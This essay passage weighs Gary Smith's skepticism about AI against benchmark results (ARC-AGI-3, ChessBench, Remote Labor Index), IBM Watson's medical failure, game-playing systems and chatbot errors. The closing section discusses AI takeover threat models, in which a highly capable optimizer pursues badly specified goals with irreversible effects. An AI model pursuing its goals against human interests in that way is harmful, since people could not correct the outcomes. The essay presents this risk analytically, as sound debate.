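A puzzle that is new to every player avoids that problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 small video games made for this purpose, most of them kept private. Chollet, whose definition of intelligence as efficient learning inspired the test, co-founded the organization. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and acts by pressing a few keys or clicking cells. There are no instructions and no stated goal, so players have to discover by experiment what the objects do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what they learned in earlier ones.

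The score depends on how quickly they learn. If a good human tester needed h actions to complete a level and the AI system needed a, the system gets

(h/a)²

for that level, up to a cap. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. That is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve all of them.

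In March 2026 the best general model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. On one game, its score rose from 0% to 97.1% when it ran inside software that researchers had designed using a few of the public games. On another, it scored 0% with or without the software. The skill it showed with the software was narrow in the way Smith describes, and much of it came from the researchers.

The scores rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup, where it can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. There, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on the adapted setup.

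If Smith's prediction covers computers in general, this result refutes it. Astra had to learn rules that nobody had told it, which is harder than adjusting to an announced change, and it usually needed fewer moves than an ordinary person. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, then modeled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. The model wrote this search itself, whereas a person had to edit the search in the tic-tac-toe example.

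Success on ARC-AGI-3 calls for caution, partly because developers can generate thousands of similar games for a model to practice on. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 used the test's color code while solving one of them, although nobody had given it the code. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ deliberately from the public ones, which limits the benefit of such practice but can't remove it. The games are also small and predictable, and each has a definite goal, so ARC Prize does not treat success at them as proof of general intelligence. Marcus (2026) doesn't either. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robust its ability to model new situations will prove.

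General models have been much worse at chess, even though they were trained on a great deal of writing about it. *ChessBench* (2026), a ranking of language models, put the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1149 Elo in July, roughly the level of a casual player. Some models still made illegal moves. The ranking's legality score multiplies a model's share of legal moves by its share of games without an illegal one. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915, so up to 8.5% of its games included an illegal move, compared with up to 24% for Claude Fable 5. When the testers gave a version of Claude Opus a list of the legal moves, its share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73%, so much of the difficulty was in working out which moves were legal.

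These results are compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, because a system could learn simple games quickly without being good at a deep one. An untrained person can finish most of the ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, while playing chess well takes years of practice. The July chess ratings also don't include GPT-6 Astra, the model that learned the new games so efficiently, because they predate it.

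## What the victories were taken to show

Computers have beaten the best players at chess, Go and Jeopardy. In his 2019 essay for Oxford University Press, Smith rejects the argument that they may therefore be far more intelligent than people, and that people should let them make the important decisions.

KataGo's losses to an amateur show how risky it is to infer intelligence from winning games. Even if computers were as clever as people, it would be risky to give them authority just because they were intelligent. For example, a brilliant lawyer who knows nothing about a case will give worse advice than an ordinary one who has studied it.

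Smith tends to combine the two steps, arguing that computers aren't intelligent and that relying on them for important decisions is therefore hazardous. But people, including Smith, rely on many things that aren't intelligent. In Mind Matters' *AI Is Still a Delusion* (2024), he writes that he uses computers almost every day for calculations and simulations that could take several lifetimes by hand. He can trust them because they have a good record at that job. A hospital or a law firm should ask for the same kind of record, and winning at Go doesn't provide one, so that part of his warning would hold even if he were wrong about whether programs understand anything.

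Smith offers little evidence that many people reason from Go to the law. *The Large Language Model (LLM) "Superpower" Illusion Dies Hard* (Mind Matters, 2025) answers a portfolio manager who had asked how AlphaGo learned to play at championship level. Smith replies that playing Go is nothing like deciding whether to settle a legal case, and that only confirmation bias could make Go victories look like evidence that ChatGPT would be a reliable lawyer. The manager hadn't made that claim, but had asked whether training can produce good decisions under uncertainty. Go is a poor example of that for a different reason, which is that both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance.

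### The danger of thinking computers smarter

For years, Smith has summarized *The AI Delusion* by saying that the real danger is that "we think computers are smarter than us", not that they actually are, and that we therefore trust them with decisions they shouldn't make.

For his demonstration in the 2019 essay, which doesn't involve games, Smith made up 1,000 people, half of whom had suffered heart attacks, and used random numbers for their spending in 100 categories. In this data, the people without heart attacks spent more on small appliances and household paper products. Such results are expected, since at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five of 100 unrelated categories will appear to matter by chance. A person would dismiss the idea that paper towels protect the heart. A program with no information about what hearts or towels are has no basis for rejecting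 it, and if the program is a black box, people can't see the finding to reject it themselves.

Smith concludes that such programs need human supervision. They need some check, but it could be a test on new data, which doesn't depend on understanding. If he had generated data for another 1,000 people, the appliance effect would have had only about a one-in-twenty chance of appearing again. Smith also describes a company that tested several background colors for its web page in nearly 100 countries. It changed the British page from blue to teal because of the results, and sales fell. A second trial in Britain might have kept the company from making the change.

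### A history of failed forecasts

Smith also thinks the record of AI forecasts should make people skeptical. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. In 1973 the Lighthill report, commissioned by a British research council, found that no part of the field had made the major impact its researchers had promised, and funding dried up. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, and disappeared again when their limits became clear. In his 2024 essay, Smith dates the current revival to the 1990s and describes it as "propelled initially by well-publicized computer victories over human opponents."

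Simon and Minsky made these forecasts decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so its victory can't have misled them. Their mistakes show that eminent researchers can be far too optimistic about dates. Simon had earlier made the same kind of mistake about chess. In 1958, he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. A computer did eventually beat the champion, but it took 39 years.

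It is hard to establish whether the game victories propelled the revival, but one did help lead to another. According to a podcast from Aventine, the IBM executive Charles Lickel was looking for a successor to Deep Blue, which had brought the company wonderful publicity, when he noticed a restaurant crowd watching Ken Jennings win at Jeopardy. But *I'll Take Cheap Publicity Stunts for 1000, Alex*, a Maclean's column from around the time of the Jeopardy match, held that Deep Blue's match had left the history of AI "largely unaffected". A VentureBeat article quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* attributes later advances in computer vision and translation to backpropagation, a method for adjusting a network's parameters, and to cheaper, more powerful hardware, neither of which depended on a computer beating a champion.

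In a Slate essay in May 2021, Smith and the business scholar Jeffrey Funk tried to show the harm that failed predictions do. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost* gives the essay's title as "Why A.I. Moonshots Miss", and The Wire reprinted the text. By "moonshot" they mean a hugely ambitious project with little chance of a quick payoff. They argue that successful technologies usually start small, as transistors did in hearing aids and radios, and that companies should use AI on modest problems first. Their favorable examples include warehouse robots that find and move packages. They also cite a report that only 11% of firms using AI were getting a sizable return.

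Some of their examples of failure are weaker than they look. They write that the Human Brain Project, to which the European Union had promised $1.3 billion, "crashed" in 2015. The project lost its leadership that year but ran until 2023. They mock the research firm Forrester for predicting $1.2 trillion for 2020 and then reporting a market of $17 billion. However, they list the first number among forecasts of gains to the whole economy, while the second is the size of one market. They also suggest that the futurist Ray Kurzweil moved his date for human-level computers from 2029 toward 2045, but he had given both dates since 2005, for different events.

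Funk and Smith's worst choice was DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins. They quote a structural biologist who called it "laughable" to say the problem had been solved and complained that DeepMind hadn't shared its code. DeepMind released the code two months later, and in 2024 two of the program's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

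### Watson

IBM's Watson is Smith's best case because IBM followed a famous game victory with a product for serious decisions. In Jeopardy, contestants hear a clue and race to press a buzzer before answering. Smith explains in *LLMs Are Still Faux Intelligence* (Mind Matters, 2023) that Watson picked out keywords, matched them to entries in a huge database that included all of Wikipedia, and used hundreds of algorithms to propose answers. It rated an answer as more likely to be correct when more algorithms agreed on it. In 2011 it beat Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the best players ever, outscoring the two combined.

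Smith thinks the score exaggerated what Watson knew. In Mind Matters' *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a "fraud"* (2019), he points out that Jennings and Rutter had to wait for a light before buzzing, while Watson received an electronic signal and reacted faster. The two men often knew the answer but couldn't buzz in first. This is a fair objection to treating the score as a comparison of knowledge, but it doesn't explain how Watson got so many answers right once it had buzzed.

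His second objection concerns the clues. According to a passage from *The AI Delusion* quoted in Mind Matters' *IBM's Watson Is NOT Our New Computer Overlord*, IBM feared that the show's staff would write puns and double meanings to trick Watson. The staff therefore agreed to choose at random from clues they had already written but never used. Robert Marks, the engineer who wrote the article, calls these "softball" questions in its subtitle, but in the text he more accurately calls the arrangement fair. Watson still guessed Toronto instead of Chicago when asked for the city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a battle.

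IBM then sold Watson to hospitals as a way to find the best cancer treatments in a literature too large for any doctor to read. The consulting firm McKinsey, which Funk and Smith say was swayed by IBM's boasts, predicted that nurses' productivity would rise by 30–50%. Marks quotes an investigation by the medical news site STAT, which found that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted Watson three years after sales began. The system still had trouble learning about different forms of cancer, and doctors outside the United States complained that its advice favored American patients and methods. IBM had published no scientific papers on how Watson affected patients.

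Smith thinks Watson failed in medicine because it could look up articles but couldn't tell good ones from bad ones. In Mind Matters' *Why Was IBM Watson a Flop in Medicine?* (2019), Marks asked him about IBM's business practices. Smith said he didn't know how to weigh the two causes, but was "pretty confident" that Watson's lack of understanding accounted for a lot of the failure. STAT's reporters put much of the blame on IBM for rushing out a product to bolster its revenue without assessing how hard it would be to use in hospitals around the world. David Howard, a health policy researcher at Emory University, suggested as a third cause that doctors have too little good evidence and often choose between drugs that no randomized trial has ever compared. If so, even a system that understood every paper could not have determined which drug was better in those cases.

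Watson's failure therefore supports Smith's warning better than it supports his explanation. A hospital that took the Jeopardy win as a sign of medical competence was wrong to do so, whichever of these causes contributed most to the failure.

### What the methods led to

Some of the people who built the game programs didn't make the inference Smith attacks. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind to work toward general intelligence, told VentureBeat in December 2018 that board games are "quite easy in some ways" because the rules specify exactly how each move changes the position. He said the real world is much trickier. DeepMind used games to train programs, which could practice millions of times and get a clear result each time. A win was evidence about the training method, which DeepMind hoped would work elsewhere even if the winning program didn't.

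Deep Blue gave that hope little support. Its search and hand-written evaluation methods were used mostly in game programs. IBM says in its history of the machine that the architecture was later applied to financial modeling, data mining and drug discovery, but this seems to refer to running many processors at once rather than to anything specific to chess. IBM's publicity linked Deep Blue to Watson, but the two systems worked in quite different ways. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, said 25 years after the match that most AI systems were "as narrow now as they were in 1997". IoT World Today's *Knowledge gaps, inaccuracies remain a weak spot for AI* reports, however, that he saw language models beginning to change this.

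*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), by Fawzi, Balog, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero that searches for faster ways to multiply two grids of numbers. Multiplying grids takes many ordinary multiplications, and the paper turns the problem of using fewer into a game for one player. Each move stands for one multiplication, so a shorter game is a faster method. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids in 47 multiplications instead of 49, in a form of arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

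DeepMind's AlphaProof went further in 2024. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's training algorithm and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A verified proof played the same role in training as a won game. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion program solved a fourth, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days, while the students had nine hours.

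Other links between the game programs and later AI are weaker. DeepMind turned to proteins after AlphaGo, but its protein program uses neither self-play nor game-tree search. Developers now train language models partly by rewarding successful answers, which broadly resembles AlphaZero's training, but calling those models products of the work on Go would be an exaggeration.

### Smith's forecasts for chatbots

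Smith has also applied the argument to chatbots, where the evidence is different because a chatbot can at least discuss the decision. In Mind Matters' *Intelligence Demands More than Pressing a Lever to Obtain Water* (October 2025), he asked two of them whether to borrow $1,200 for a refrigerator over one year at 12% interest or over 20 years at 1%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both compared the total payments, about $1,279 and $1,324, and favored the one-year loan, though GPT-5 added that the other was easier on the monthly budget. Both ignored that a dollar paid in 20 years is a much lighter burden than a dollar paid next month. If the borrower can earn 5% a year on savings, the payments on the long loan are worth about $836 today and those on the short one about $1,245. The short loan is cheaper only if savings earn less than about 0.4%, so Smith was right that the advice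 was bad. He concluded that training might fix the answer for particular loans but wouldn't prepare a model for variations, and he doubted that LLMs would ever give consistently reliable advice.

That is a lot to conclude from one question and two models. Smith had also generalized from little evidence in 2024, when he told three chatbots that he had two coins, one slightly heavier, and asked how many weighings on a balance scale it would take to find the heavier one. The answer is one. ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Copilot both invented a third coin, and Google's Gemini put the two coins on the same side of the scale. Smith took this as an easy demonstration that LLMs "cannot do logical reasoning".

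In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that he found it with Claude, the company's model. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A system that can do this can reason logically, whether or not one thinks it understands.

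The proof doesn't settle Smith's forecast about advice. A computer checked all 17 million lines of Lean, so nobody has to trust Claude to accept the proof. Smith's favorite example of advice, and a good one, is a lawyer whose client must accept or refuse a plea bargain before the trial starts. The lawyer has to judge the jury, the prosecutor and how the client would do as a witness. There is no such checker for the lawyer's advice, and the outcome will never show whether it was sound.

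Writing for Mind Matters in early 2025, Smith summed up his objection to chatbots by saying that people who know the answer don't need to ask, and "if you don't know the answer, you can't trust one." Many tasks fall between these two cases because they are hard to do but much easier to check. A client who couldn't design a building or edit a film can often tell whether the result is any good.

Change has been fastest in paid work of this kind. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. It still fell short on most projects, so a client who accepted all its work unchecked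 would be making the mistake Smith warns about. But the figure is hard to reconcile with his view, repeated as late as June 2026, that these systems have limited practical economic value.

Economists have started to wonder about their own jobs. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) opened a November lecture at Emory, *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, with the "existential crisis" among mathematicians after AI systems solved a series of famous open problems. He then asked whether AI would replace research assistants, graduate students and professors in economics, though he describes himself as an optimist.

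Gelman, who has often published Smith's examples on his blog, interprets this pattern in *Retroactively Validated Hype*. In his account, a company claims its AI can do something, Smith shows that it can't, and a year later it can, or nearly can. Gelman contrasts this with projects such as the hyperloop, which he doesn't expect ever to do what was claimed. He also thinks developers respond to examples like Smith's by making general improvements, not just by patching individual questions, though some of his readers doubted this.

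Gelman's point counts against Smith's use of the word "never", but it doesn't justify the original hype. A hospital that bought Watson didn't benefit from what Claude could do in 2026. Someone deciding whether to trust a system needs to know what it can do now, and Smith's tests were often more useful for that than the companies' claims.

Smith may have softened a little. In February 2026 he criticized a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that AI would match people at most professional tasks, including law, within 12 to 18 months. A reader asked GPT-5.2 to comment on Smith's article. The resulting critique agreed that full automation so soon was implausible but called Smith "less convincing when making categorical impossibility claims." Smith sent the critique to the computer scientist George Montañez and called it "impressive," according to Montañez's *Of Logic and Lawyers*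 (Mind Matters, 2026). Montañez was less impressed, noting that ChatGPT had also advised someone to walk to a car wash 100 meters away, which would have left the car at home.

### Could a machine take over without understanding?

Smith also cites the lack of understanding to dismiss the fear that AI will take over the world. He borrows a joke from Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and was quoted in *Quanta Magazine* (2021) as saying that while AI is still stumped by pronouns, "it's hard to believe that it will take over the world." Programs now resolve the Winograd schemas Etzioni had in mind. By the same reasoning, their success should be alarming, but it is doubtful that skill with pronouns is a good guide to the danger either way.

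Dafoe and Russell (2016) had already given Etzioni a better reply in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the danger comes from deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", when the results may be unpredictable and irreversible. The machine doesn't have to become conscious or malevolent. A system that is very good at reaching a badly chosen goal could do great harm even if it had no concept of harm.

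The game programs support part of this reply. AlphaZero can beat any human chess player without knowing that people care about winning, so a machine doesn't need to understand people to defeat them. But AlphaZero had the exact rules and an opponent who could act only on the board. To defeat people outside a game, a system would have to learn how the world responds to its actions, and the chess results are not evidence that it could.

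Some of the people most worried that AI will cause human extinction accept that current systems have odd gaps. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists KataGo's blind spot along with models that misread clocks or got stuck in a Pokémon game. It argues that human strengths and weaknesses are a poor guide to which tasks will be hard for AI, and that nobody knows how long the shallowness will last. Smith expects it to last as long as models learn from text without knowing how words relate to the world.

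The two sides still share a practical worry. People who overrate a system are likely to give it control over more decisions, which makes any error in its goals more dangerous. Smith fears that the system won't be intelligent enough to make those decisions, while Dafoe and Russell fear that it will be very good at pursuing the wrong goals.
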